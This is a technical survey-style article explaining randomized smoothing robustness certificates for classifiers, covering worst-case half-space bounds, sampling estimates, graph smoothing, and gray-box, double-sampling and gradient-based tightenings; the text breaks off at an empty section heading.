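# Gray-box robustness certificates: using gradients, invariances and graph structure to tighten randomized smoothing

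## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a machine-learning classifier's answer. It runs an existing classifier on many randomly perturbed copies of the input and returns the most common answer. The share of copies that agree determines a distance within which no attacker can change the majority answer. Because the proof uses only these votes, the method works for networks far too large to analyse directly. But the guarantee is pessimistic, because it has to hold for the worst classifier that could have produced the same votes, and the real one may be much more robust. Gray-box certificates rule out some of these worst cases by using a known fact about the model, such as a bound on its gradients.

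### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that deliberately chosen changes to a test image, too small for a person to notice, could alter a deep network's prediction almost at will. It named such altered images "adversarial examples". Support vector machines are vulnerable too, as shown in independent work by Biggio and coauthors that *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites alongside their attacks on neural networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) noted that models misclassify these images with high confidence, so the confidence score does not reveal the error.

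Many defences against such attacks are empirical. The best known, adversarial training, finds successful attacks during training and adds the attacked inputs to the training set. Testing such a model shows only that the attacks used in the test failed, and better attacks later defeated many defences that had passed such tests.

A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same for every input in a stated set around a given input $x$. For images, the set is often a ball containing every $x+\delta$ whose perturbation $\delta$ has Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$ below some $R$, the certified radius. If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by its full range, or a hundred pixels by a tenth of that range each. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A confidently wrong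 prediction at $x$ can also be certified, in which case the model is wrong across the whole ball. A missing certificate is not evidence of an attack, because smoothing, like most scalable methods, can fail to certify a robust prediction.

One way to certify a prediction is to analyze the network's weights. For networks with ReLU activations, which are very common, deciding exactly whether an attack exists within a given radius is NP-complete. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that no exact method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a second classifier derived from the original network, rather than the original network itself.

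### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

The original model $f$ is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ most often gives when Gaussian noise perturbs the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Every coordinate receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which is the same at every input. The certificate applies only to $g$, and $f$ may remain as fragile as before. The method works roughly because the noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A small change to the input therefore leaves the distribution of noisy copies mostly unchanged, so the vote cannot shift by much.

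To make "by much" exact, write $A$ for the winning class at $x$ and $p$ for the probability that $f$ answers $A$ on a noisy copy of $x$. The attacker replaces $x$ with $x+\delta$. If $f$ still answers $A$ on more than half of the noisy copies of $x+\delta$, the smoothed prediction stands. But the proof uses no information about $f$ except $p$, so the guarantee has to hold for every classifier $h$ with the same vote share. This turns certification into a minimisation, which Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, state as a search for the worst-case classifier in a set that contains the real one:

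$$\min_{h}\ \Pr[h(x+\delta+\varepsilon)=A]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr[h(x+\varepsilon)=A]= p.$$

If the minimum exceeds one half, every classifier with vote share $p$, including $f$, keeps its majority at $x+\delta$. Nearly every gray-box method changes this problem only by shrinking the set over which $h$ ranges.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The search over all possible classifiers has a closed-form answer, which comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. The lemma describes the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample. Here the two distributions are the noise around $x$, with density $\mu_0$, and the noise around $x+\delta$, with density $\mu_1$.

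If $h$ answers $A$ at a point $z$, this adds $\mu_0(z)$ to the vote share at $x$, which must reach $p$, and $\mu_1(z)$ to the vote share at $x+\delta$, which the worst-case classifier minimizes. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) treats this as a fractional knapsack problem, which is solved by adding points in increasing order of the ratio $\mu_1(z)/\mu_0(z)$ until the vote share at $x$ reaches $p$. The worst-case classifier therefore answers $A$ exactly on the set $S$ where this ratio is below some threshold $t$, with $t$ set so that $S$ has probability $p$ under $\mu_0$.

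No other classifier $h$ with vote share $p$ at $x$ has a lower vote share at $x+\delta$ than this one. Since both have the same vote share at $x$, any probability under $\mu_0$ that $h$ loses inside $S$ equals the probability it gains outside. Each unit of that probability adds at most $t$ to the vote share at $x+\delta$ inside $S$ and more than $t$ outside, so the exchange cannot lower the vote share there.

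For Gaussian noise the ratio is simple. Dividing the two densities gives

$$\frac{\mu_1(z)}{\mu_0(z)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^\top(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and $z$ enters only through $\delta^\top(z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the attack. Setting a ceiling on the ratio means setting a ceiling on that distance. So $S$ is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. The worst-case classifier answers $A$ on the near side of this wall and something else on the far side, and the attacker walks straight at it.

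It remains to place the wall. Along any one direction the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. For the near side to hold probability $p$, the wall must stand at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. When the attacker moves the centre of the noise a distance $\|\delta\|_2$ towards it, the gap shrinks to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2$, and the vote share for $A$ falls to

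$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This exceeds one half as long as the centre has not reached the wall, so the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

When $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.8$, the prediction is safe against every perturbation shorter than $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)\approx 0.84$. The worst-case vote share is about 0.63 at distance 0.5 and 0.44 at distance 1. Raising $p$ to 0.99 would extend the radius to 2.33. Doubling $\sigma$ would double the radius if $p$ stayed at 0.8, but $p$ rarely stays the same because heavier noise destroys more of the image.

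With more than two classes, $A$ does not need to beat all the others combined. Cohen and colleagues also prove a version that compares $A$ with just the runner-up. If the runner-up's vote share is $p_B$, the radius becomes $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B))$. In the example, if the runner-up holds 0.1 of the votes, with the rest scattered over other classes, the radius grows from 0.84 to 1.06.

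### What "tight" means

A certificate is tight if it cannot be enlarged without more information, because some admissible classifier fails just beyond it. The half-space from the argument above is such a classifier. For any $\delta$ longer than $R$, the half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$ has a vote share of exactly $p$ at $x$ and loses its majority at $x+\delta$.

Earlier proofs gave smaller radii for the same votes. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), Lecuyer and coauthors derived the first bounds from differential privacy, but these were loose; Li and coauthors tightened them with Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are; and Cohen and colleagues then reached the optimum through hypothesis testing. The same radius also follows from a limit on slope, which is the starting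 point of *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). As the input moves, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. In the example, it starts at 0.84, so the input must move at least 0.84 units before it reaches zero, where $p=0.5$.

The bound is tight in the sense that a linear base classifier attains it. Smoothing leaves that classifier's predictions unchanged, and $R$ equals the exact distance from $x$ to its decision boundary. A deep network need not have a flat boundary at distance $R$, and its prediction may stay the same well beyond that distance, but the vote share at $x$ does not show whether it does. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) observes that any two functions with the same smoothed value at $x$ share the same worst-case bound. The bound is also pessimistic because the proof assumes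 a different worst-case classifier for each direction of attack, with a boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, whereas a real attacker faces one fixed network.

### Estimating the vote share

The formula depends on $p$, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network because it is an integral of the network's decisions over all possible noise. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. They first run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class $A$, then draw 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for $A$. Reusing the first 100 votes would bias the estimate upward, because those votes helped choose $A$.

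The share of votes could exceed the true $p$ by chance, which would make the radius too large. The procedure therefore uses a lower confidence bound on $p$, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of $p$ at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability $\alpha$. The radius increases with $p$, so an underestimate gives a smaller but still valid radius. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains.

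Suppose the classifier assigns class $A$ to 80,000 of 100,000 noisy copies, with $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.001$. The lower bound on the probability of $A$ is then about 0.796 and the radius is 0.83, slightly below the 0.84 we would get if we knew the probability was exactly 0.8. If the classifier assigns $A$ to 80 of only 100 copies, the bound drops to about 0.65 and the radius to about 0.4.

The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. With $\alpha=0.001$, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which $g$ is not robust. This probability is over the random draws and describes the procedure over many uses. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out that a confidence interval gives no guarantee about an individual estimate once it has been computed. If 10,000 images are certified, the expected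 number of false radii is at most ten, but there is no way to tell which ones they are. The same work shows that the standard Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly too conservative and that a randomized version achieves a coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier labels all $n$ copies $A$, the lower bound is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, so $R$ cannot exceed $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. For 100,000 samples and $\alpha=0.001$, this limit is about $3.8\sigma$, even for a classifier that returns the same label for every input, and it grows very slowly with more samples. The theorem also applies to $g$ itself, whereas a deployed system has to estimate $g$'s answer from a finite sample. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can therefore push the vote so close to an even split that the system abstains, even though the exact majority is still $A$.

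Certification is slow because it needs many samples. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, whereas a prediction without a certificate from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists the number of samples as one of the method's two main limitations. The other is that the base classifier needs suitable training. The theorem holds for any $f$, but a network trained only on clean images tends to classify noisy copies of an image inconsistently, and when $p$ is near one half, the certified radius is close to zero. The usual remedy is to add the same Gaussian noise during training.

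Cohen and colleagues used noise-trained networks to correctly classify and certify 49% of their ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. The larger radius required raising the noise level $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1, which reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 67% to 44%. These were the first tight certificates at ImageNet scale, and they also show how much could be gained from extra knowledge that increases the radius without more noise.

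### Smoothing binary data

Gaussian noise suits pixels but makes little sense for data made up of zeros and ones. The main example here is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges connecting some pairs of them. Its adjacency matrix has one entry per pair of nodes, 1 for an edge and 0 for none. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) smooths such data by flipping entries at random. A 0 becomes a 1 with probability $p_+$, which adds an edge, and a 1 becomes a 0 with probability $p_-$, which deletes one. The adversary also has a separate budget for each kind of change, with at most $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions anywhere in the input. A different scheme, ablation, hides parts of the input behind a fixed token.

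The method uses two probabilities because real graphs are sparse. One version of Cora-ML, a common test graph of scientific papers and their citations, has 2,810 nodes and an average of 6 edges per node. Flipping every entry with probability 0.01 would add about 79,000 random edges, or about 28 per node, far outnumbering the real ones. A small $p_+$ with a large $p_-$ perturbs the graph heavily without adding so many edges.

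The minimisation over classifiers and the knapsack argument are the same as before, but the solution has a different shape. The noise acts identically on every entry where the clean and attacked inputs agree, so the likelihood ratio depends only on how many of the $r_a+r_d$ entries changed by the attacker are flipped by the noise. The possible noisy inputs therefore fall into $r_a+r_d+1$ regions of constant ratio, however large the graph. The worst-case classifier predicts $A$ region by region, starting where noisy copies of the clean input are most likely relative to those of the attacked input, until its probability of predicting $A$ on noisy copies of the clean input reaches $p$.

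When the two kinds of flip have different probabilities, the same vote share can certify different numbers of deletions and additions. Let $p_+=0.01$, $p_-=0.6$ and again $p=0.8$, and suppose the attacker deletes a single 1. That entry is still a 1 in 0.4 of the noisy copies of the clean input, but in only 0.01 of the copies of the attacked input. The worst-case classifier therefore answers $A$ whenever the entry is a 1, which supplies half of the required 0.8 on the clean copies and adds only 0.01 to $A$'s share of the attacked copies. The other 0.4 has to come from copies where the entry is a 0. These make up 0.6 of the clean copies, so the classifier answers $A$ on two thirds of them. They make up 0.99 of the attacked copies, so this adds 0.66 to $A$'s share there. The total is 0.67, which is still a majority. If the attacker instead adds a single 1, the entry is a 0 in 0.99 of the clean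 copies and 0.6 of the attacked ones. The classifier can then reach the required 0.8 using only copies where the entry is a 0, which gives $A$ just 0.485 of the attacked copies. The vote share of 0.8 therefore certifies one deletion but no additions.

Lee and coauthors had earlier solved the special case $p_+=p_-$ using a number of regions that grows with the square of the input size. On discretized ImageNet images, Bojchevski and colleagues report computing the same certified accuracies in 2.5 milliseconds, compared with four days for the older method. These times exclude sampling, which is the same for both.

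### Graph neural networks and their receptive fields

In node classification the task is to label every node of a graph. In a citation graph the nodes might be papers, each with a list of features recording which words it contains, and the label is the paper's field. A graph neural network uses both the features and the edges. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, brought several existing models for molecules into one framework, message passing, in which a network computes a node's representation by repeatedly combining those of its neighbours. In the notation of Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, layer $\ell$ computes

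$$h_v^{(\ell)}=\Psi^{(\ell)}_{u\in\mathcal N(v)\cup\{v\}}\!\left(h_v^{(\ell-1)},h_u^{(\ell-1)}\right),$$

where $\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of node $v$, $h_v^{(0)}$ holds the node's own features, and $\Psi^{(\ell)}$ is a learned function that transforms and aggregates what arrives. After the last layer, the largest entry of $h_v$ gives the label.

Suppose four papers are in a row, A–B–C–D, each connected to the next. Each paper has a single number as its feature, 9 for D and 0 for the others, and each layer replaces a paper's number with the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. After one layer, C holds 3, while A and B still hold 0. After two layers, B holds 1 and A still holds 0. D first affects A in the third layer, after which A holds 0.5. In a network with $k$ layers, a node's output can depend only on nodes at most $k$ edges away. This $k$-hop neighbourhood is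 the node's receptive field. In a two-layer network, A's receptive field consists of A, B and C.

Bojchevski and colleagues applied their certificate to three such architectures without using any of this structure. For changes to the features on Cora-ML, with a standard graph convolutional network as the base classifier, the largest certified radius, averaged over nodes, was about 2 for both additions and deletions when every entry was flipped with probability 0.1. With $p_+=0.01$ and $p_-=0.6$, it rose to 3.4 additions and 10 deletions. Certificates against added edges were the hardest to obtain, presumably because most nodes have only a handful of real neighbours, which a few false ones easily outweigh. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the models was really robust, least of all to changes in the edges.

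Some of that weakness comes from the proof. Their certificate depends on how many entries the attacker changes, not where they are in the graph. In the row of four papers, if the attacker can change features but not edges, D's features cannot affect how a two-layer network labels A, whatever the network's weights. But the minimisation includes classifiers for which they do, so a changed word in D counts against A's certified radius as much as a changed word in A.

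## What makes a certificate gray-box

A certificate is black-box if its proof uses only the model's answers, white-box if it uses the model's internals, and gray-box if it uses some of both. For example, the builder of a graph neural network knows its number of layers, and therefore the extent of every receptive field, before counting any votes.

### Black box, white box and what lies between

White-box certificates use a model's weights and activation functions, so each proof covers only the operations it analyses. Scholten and colleagues give the example of a certificate by Zügner and Günnemann that applies only to the graph convolutional network architecture.

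Black-box certificates use only the labels that the model returns for inputs of the certifier's choosing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, put all the useful information of this kind into one form. The certifier picks weighting functions $w_i$ over the inputs and measures the numbers

$$\int w_i(z)\,\mathbf 1[f(z)=A]\,dz=c_i ,$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If $w_i$ is the density of the noise around $x$, then $c_i$ is the vote share $p$. Integrals are necessary because any finite set of points has probability zero under continuous noise, so labels at single points place no limit on a vote share.

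Gray-box certificates add that $f$ belongs to some family $\mathcal F$, a fact that comes from the model's design or training and not from its answers. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, define such a certificate for votes collected under several kinds of noise. In the notation used here, it solves

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal F}\ \Pr[h(x+\delta+\varepsilon)=A]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \int w_i(z)\,\mathbf 1[h(z)=A]\,dz=c_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

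This is a black-box certificate if $\mathcal F$ contains every classifier. If $\mathcal F$ contains only $f$, the problem is white-box and the votes are unnecessary.

### Why a true constraint never hurts

Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers that satisfy the constraints collected so far, and $V(\mathcal H,\delta)$ the lowest vote share for $A$ that any of them has at $x+\delta$. A new fact cuts $\mathcal H$ down to a smaller set $\mathcal H'$. If the fact is true, $f$ is still in $\mathcal H'$, and therefore

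$$V(\mathcal H,\delta)\ \le\ V(\mathcal H',\delta)\ \le\ \Pr[f(x+\delta+\varepsilon)=A].$$

The left inequality holds because a minimum over fewer candidates cannot be lower. Every $\delta$ that passed the test $V>\tfrac12$ before still passes it, so the certified set stays the same or grows. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument for facts about the smoothed classifier near $x$, and Ettedgui and colleagues make it for votes under additional noise.

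The right-hand inequality holds only if the fact is true. A false fact may exclude $f$, and the bound can then exceed the real vote share, so the certificate no longer guarantees robustness. The same inequality limits how much a true fact can help, because no valid certificate extends past the point where $g$ changes its answer. For a linear base classifier, the half-space bound is already exact, so no further fact can improve it.

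A true fact may also leave the bound unchanged, because the bound rises only if the fact rules out every classifier that attains the old minimum. For example, learning that the region where $f$ returns $A$ is convex leaves the radius at $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, because the old worst case is a half-space, which is also convex.

All this holds for exact vote shares. In practice they are estimated, and each additional estimate takes some of the samples and some of the permitted chance of error. Li and colleagues split 100,000 samples equally between two noise distributions and allowed each estimate half of the usual 0.1% chance of error. For standard Gaussian smoothing, such a split would lower the largest radius that $p$ alone can certify from $3.8\sigma$ to $3.6\sigma$. The extra constraint usually more than makes up for this loss, but for one of their models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten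 digits, the share of images certified at radius 0.25 fell from 95.2% to 95.1%. On ImageNet they avoided part of the loss by using all the samples for the original noise whenever every copy drawn so far had the same label.

### Three uses of model knowledge

The argument above covers knowledge that excludes worst-case classifiers. For example, message-interception certificates for graphs exclude any classifier whose answer changes under attack on a noisy copy where every message from the attacked nodes is intercepted.

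Knowledge about the classifier can also enlarge a certified set after the minimisation. Suppose a black-box certificate covers a ball around a set of points in space, and the smoothed classifier gives the same prediction however its input is rotated. Then every input that can be rotated into the ball also has the label $A$. This step works for any certified set, however it was computed, but does not change the minimisation. Schuchardt and Günnemann use it as a baseline and then add the invariance to the minimisation, which yields the best certificate obtainable from the invariance and the vote share.

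Collective certificates use knowledge differently again, to make an attacker share one budget over many predictions. Take two nodes whose receptive fields do not overlap. Each has a base certificate, that is, a certificate for its own prediction alone, against one changed node, and the attacker may change three. Considered separately, neither prediction is safe. But to flip both, the attacker would need two changes in each receptive field, four in all, so at least one prediction survives. In general,

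$$\min_{\delta}\sum_n \mathbf 1[\text{prediction } n \text{ survives } \delta]\ \ge\ \sum_n \min_{\delta}\,\mathbf 1[\text{prediction } n \text{ survives } \delta].$$

The left side uses one attack for all predictions, while the right side uses a separate attack for each. If we didn't know the receptive fields, we could not rule out that the same three changes flip both nodes, and the two sides would be equal.

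This leaves each base certificate unchanged, so it can be combined with methods that strengthen those certificates. Scholten and colleagues expect large gains from using their own certificates in a collective one, since an attacker cannot control the direct neighbours of all nodes at once.

### The dispute over gradient certificates

Schuchardt and Günnemann, like Scholten and colleagues, list gradient-based certificates as earlier gray-box work. But Mohapatra and colleagues, who developed one of these certificates, say they work under the "restrictive black-box model", with access only to class labels.

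The disagreement comes from the word "gradient". These certificates use the gradient of the smoothed vote share, not that of the base classifier. One can estimate the vote share's gradient for any $f$ by setting the noise vectors of copies not labelled $A$ to zero, averaging over all copies, and dividing by $\sigma^2$. That gradient is an integral of the form above, with the derivative of the noise density as the weighting function. Li and colleagues therefore class gradients as black-box information, along with their own double sampling, which adds the votes under a second noise distribution. They put knowledge of a model's structure in a separate group, which includes a certificate by Awasthi and coauthors for classifiers that first project the input onto a low-dimensional space, and one by Lee and coauthors for decision trees. The decision-tree certificate is computed using the tree itself,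 so it is close to a white-box method.

By the definition given here, Li and colleagues are right that neither gradient certificates nor double sampling is gray-box. The other usage is understandable, since gradient certificates gain in the same way as gray-box ones, by excluding worst-case classifiers that are consistent with the vote share alone. But the two can fail differently, because gradient certificates rely on a measured quantity, which is available for every classifier and is wrong only with a probability that the certifier sets in advance. Gray-box certificates rely on a claim about the model's design, which holds only for some models and can be impossible to verify by testing. A finite number of queries cannot establish, for instance, that a network ignores every possible rotation.

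### Why the vote share is too little in high dimension

Researchers looked for extra information largely because of a problem with non-Euclidean norms. The $\ell_q$ norm of a perturbation $\delta$ (usually written $\ell_p$ in the literature) is $(\sum_i|\delta_i|^q)^{1/q}$. As $q$ grows, it approaches the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any coordinate. An attacker who may change each of $d$ pixel values by up to $r$ can produce a perturbation of Euclidean length $r\sqrt d$, so a Euclidean radius $R$ guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $R/\sqrt d$. For general $q\ge 2$, the guaranteed radius is $R/d^{\,1/2-1/q}$.

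An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution consists of 150,528 numbers, whose square root is 388. Dividing the radius of 0.84 from the earlier example by 388 gives protection against changes of 0.0022 per value, about half of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A larger $R$ would offset this, but higher resolution does not automatically increase $R$. Li and colleagues found nearly the same distribution of vote shares at $\sigma=0.5$ for networks on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a downscaled version with 12,288 numbers per image. With equal vote shares, the $\ell_\infty$ radius is 3.5 times smaller on the larger images.

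Changing the noise distribution does not remove the problem. As Ettedgui and colleagues recount, Blum and coauthors showed that noise strong enough to certify high-dimensional images in such norms leaves a trivial classifier. Kumar and coauthors showed that for certain families of noise the largest certifiable radius shrinks as $1/d^{\,1/2-1/q}$. Yang and coauthors generalised this result, and Wu and coauthors proved an equivalent one for $q>2$ and any noise that is the same in every direction.

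These theorems concern certificates computed from the vote share alone. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that under Gaussian noise the smoothed vote share is regular enough that its derivatives of every order at $x$ determine it everywhere, so measuring them all would show exactly where $g$ changes its answer. They conclude that the impossibility results cannot hold for certificates that use higher-order information. They are right that the proof technique does not carry over to these certificates, but the size of the exact radius still depends on $g$.

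### Double sampling

Li and colleagues keep the smoothed classifier as it is and measure how often $f$ answers $A$ under a second noise distribution, which serves only the proof. Write $\nu$ for the density of this second noise around $x$. The worst-case classifier must now match two vote shares, and it answers $A$ where

$$\mu_1(z)<\lambda_0\,\mu_0(z)+\lambda_1\,\nu(z),$$

with $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ set so that both shares come out right. With $\lambda_1=0$ this is the old threshold on $\mu_1/\mu_0$. For the noise they use, a binary search finds the two numbers, which adds between 3 and 11 seconds per image. Sampling takes about 200 seconds on ImageNet.

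One well-chosen extra distribution can make the certificate exact. Suppose the input is a single number, $x=0$, with $\sigma=1$, and $f$ returns $A$ between $-1.28$ and $1.28$. The vote share of $A$ is 0.8, and the usual radius is 0.84. Now draw a second set of copies from the same Gaussian, but discard those outside this interval. Every remaining copy gets the label $A$. Since the interval has probability 0.8 under the full Gaussian, it accounts for the whole vote share of $A$. So $f$ cannot return $A$ anywhere else, and the two vote shares determine $f$ completely. The radius rises to 1.27, which is where the output of $g$ actually changes. Li and colleagues prove this in general for two classes, and for $C$ classes with $C-1$ extra distributions. But the second noise distribution must cover exactly the region where $f$ returns one particular class, and finding that region for a neural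 network is the original difficulty.

Their result on dimension needs a weaker condition, which they call concentration: $f$ returns $A$ on essentially all inputs within some distance $T$ of $x$, where a fixed share of Gaussian noise vectors are shorter than $T$. In high dimension nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, so $T$ is also close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. The smoothing noise is a generalized Gaussian with density proportional to $\|\varepsilon\|_2^{-2k}\exp(-\|\varepsilon\|_2^2/2\sigma'^2)$, where $k$ is less than $d/2$ by at most 15 and $\sigma'$ keeps the average squared length at $\sigma^2 d$. The second noise is the same distribution cut off at length $T$. For large enough $d$, double sampling then certifies a Euclidean radius of at least $0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d$, which gives an $\ell_\infty$ radius of at least $0.02\,\sigma$ however large the image.

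The change of noise is essential. If all copies from the second distribution get the label $A$, the worst-case classifier must answer $A$ throughout the ball of radius $T$, so $g$ still answers $A$ if noise around the attacked input lands in this ball more than half the time. Under the generalized Gaussian the lengths vary widely, and slightly more than half of the noise vectors have a squared length below 98% of the average. These stay inside the ball after a shift of $0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d$. Standard Gaussian noise has almost no such spread. If $f$ answers $A$ only inside the ball, a shift proportional to $\sqrt d$ pushes nearly every copy out of it, and $g$ changes its answer. Li and colleagues prove that no certification method can reach a radius of $c\sqrt d$ in this case, for any constant $c>0$, even with every derivative available, because $g$ is not robust at that radius.

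To test whether real networks satisfy the condition, Li and colleagues drew 1,000 random perturbations at each of many lengths for 89 correctly classified ImageNet images. For most images, the network was almost always right up to some length and almost always wrong beyond it, roughly as concentration requires. But in their simulations, sampling error quickly suppresses the growth with $\sqrt d$, because a finite sample can never show that the second vote share is exactly 1.

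The measured gains are therefore moderate. The figures below are for generalized Gaussian smoothing with $\sigma=1$, networks trained on noisy images, and 100,000 samples per image for each method. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

| Data set | Correct and certified at radius 2: one noise | Two noises | Average certified radius: one noise | Two noises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5% | 34.1% | 1.550 | 1.629 |
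| CIFAR-10 | 4.1% | 6.4% | 0.447 | 0.469 |
| ImageNet | 13.7% | 18.7% | 0.677 | 0.750 |

Both methods certify the same smoothed classifier, so the difference comes only from the proof. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the strongest training methods of the time, certified from the vote share alone, did as well as their method or slightly better. They suspect that training is the reason, since existing methods aim for a high vote share and training on generalized Gaussian noise weakens concentration.

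### How far noise alone can go

Ettedgui and colleagues ask how far the usual certificate falls below the perfect one, which is the lowest vote share that $g$ itself has anywhere within the attack radius, and whether votes under more kinds of noise could close the whole gap. In their example, the noise is uniform over a ball of radius $r$. Votes under this noise carry no information about inputs outside the ball, so the worst-case classifier is wrong everywhere outside it. Even if $f$ always answers $A$, the certificate can count only the overlap between the ball around the original input and the ball around the attacked one. For a shift of $0.2r$, the overlap is 85% of the volume in 3 dimensions and 31% in 100. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image it is less than one part in ten million, so the certificate fails completely even though no attack can change this classifier's answer.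 For cone-shaped decision boundaries, they prove that the gap is greatest where the boundary curves most sharply and vanishes as it flattens.

They also found a way to detect the loss in trained networks. Wherever the certificate from a single uniform noise distribution is exact, the vote share must fall as the noise radius grows. When they increased the radius by 0.05 on CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise, the vote share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. For those images, better information about $f$ would give a higher bound.

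Enough extra noises can bring the bound as close to the perfect certificate as desired. The proof, for uniform noise on a cube, divides the space into a grid of small cubes and samples each one separately. If all the samples from a cube get the label $A$, that cube lies inside the region where $f$ returns $A$, and a finer grid approximates that region more closely. But the number of cubes grows exponentially with dimension. Cutting each axis of a CIFAR-10 image in two gives $2^{3072}$ cubes. Computing the worst-case classifier for many noises is also a hard optimisation problem, and Ettedgui and colleagues leave a working implementation to later research.

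Li and colleagues avoid needing exponentially many noises by adding a single one, but this works only because the shape of that noise already contains the decision region. Knowing the general form of the model's decision boundary can also keep the number of noises small, and it requires less information. Ettedgui and colleagues show that if the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at $x$, its angle can be computed from the votes under two uniform noises of different radius, which makes the certificate perfect in any dimension. No trained network has a boundary this simple, but they suggest that a limited number of noises might also be enough for the piecewise linear boundaries of ReLU networks.

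## Certificates from the gradient of the smoothed classifier

Double sampling gets extra information by drawing votes under a second noise distribution. The original votes also contain information that the standard certificate ignores, because each vote comes with a known noise vector. If the copies labelled $A$ lie mostly to one side of $x$, the vote share rises in that direction, and its gradient measures how steeply. In 2020, Levine and colleagues and Mohapatra and colleagues derived the same Euclidean certificate from this gradient at about the same time. Levine and colleagues call the method "second-order smoothing" because it limits the curvature of the vote share, while Mohapatra and colleagues refer to "first-order" information because the method uses only first derivatives.

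### Reading the gradient off the votes

Let $p(x)$ be the vote share of $A$ as a function of the input:

$$p(x)=\int \mathbf 1[f(z)=A]\,\mu_0(z)\,dz .$$

Only the noise density $\mu_0$ depends on $x$. Moving the centre of a Gaussian changes its density at $z$ at the rate $\mu_0(z)\,(z-x)/\sigma^2$, and $z-x$ is the noise vector $\varepsilon$. Therefore

$$\nabla p(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\varepsilon\,\mathbf 1[f(x+\varepsilon)=A]\big].$$

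The gradient exists even though $f$ jumps from one label to another, and estimating it takes no extra runs of the network.

The alternative of averaging the base classifier's gradients at the noisy copies is impossible if the classifier returns only labels, and unreliable if it returns continuous scores. Levine and colleagues give an example in which one component of the base gradient is $2N$ with probability $1/(2N)$ and zero otherwise, as happens when a score rises very steeply in a narrow region. The mean is 1, but all $N$ samples miss the steep region more than half the time. Ruling out such cases requires a bound on the base classifier's slope, which ordinary networks do not come with.

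Among all classifiers with vote share $p$, the half-space has the largest smoothed gradient, with norm $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.8$, this maximum is 0.28. If the true gradient norm is smaller, $f$ cannot be the half-space on which the standard certificate is based.

### From a half-space to a slab

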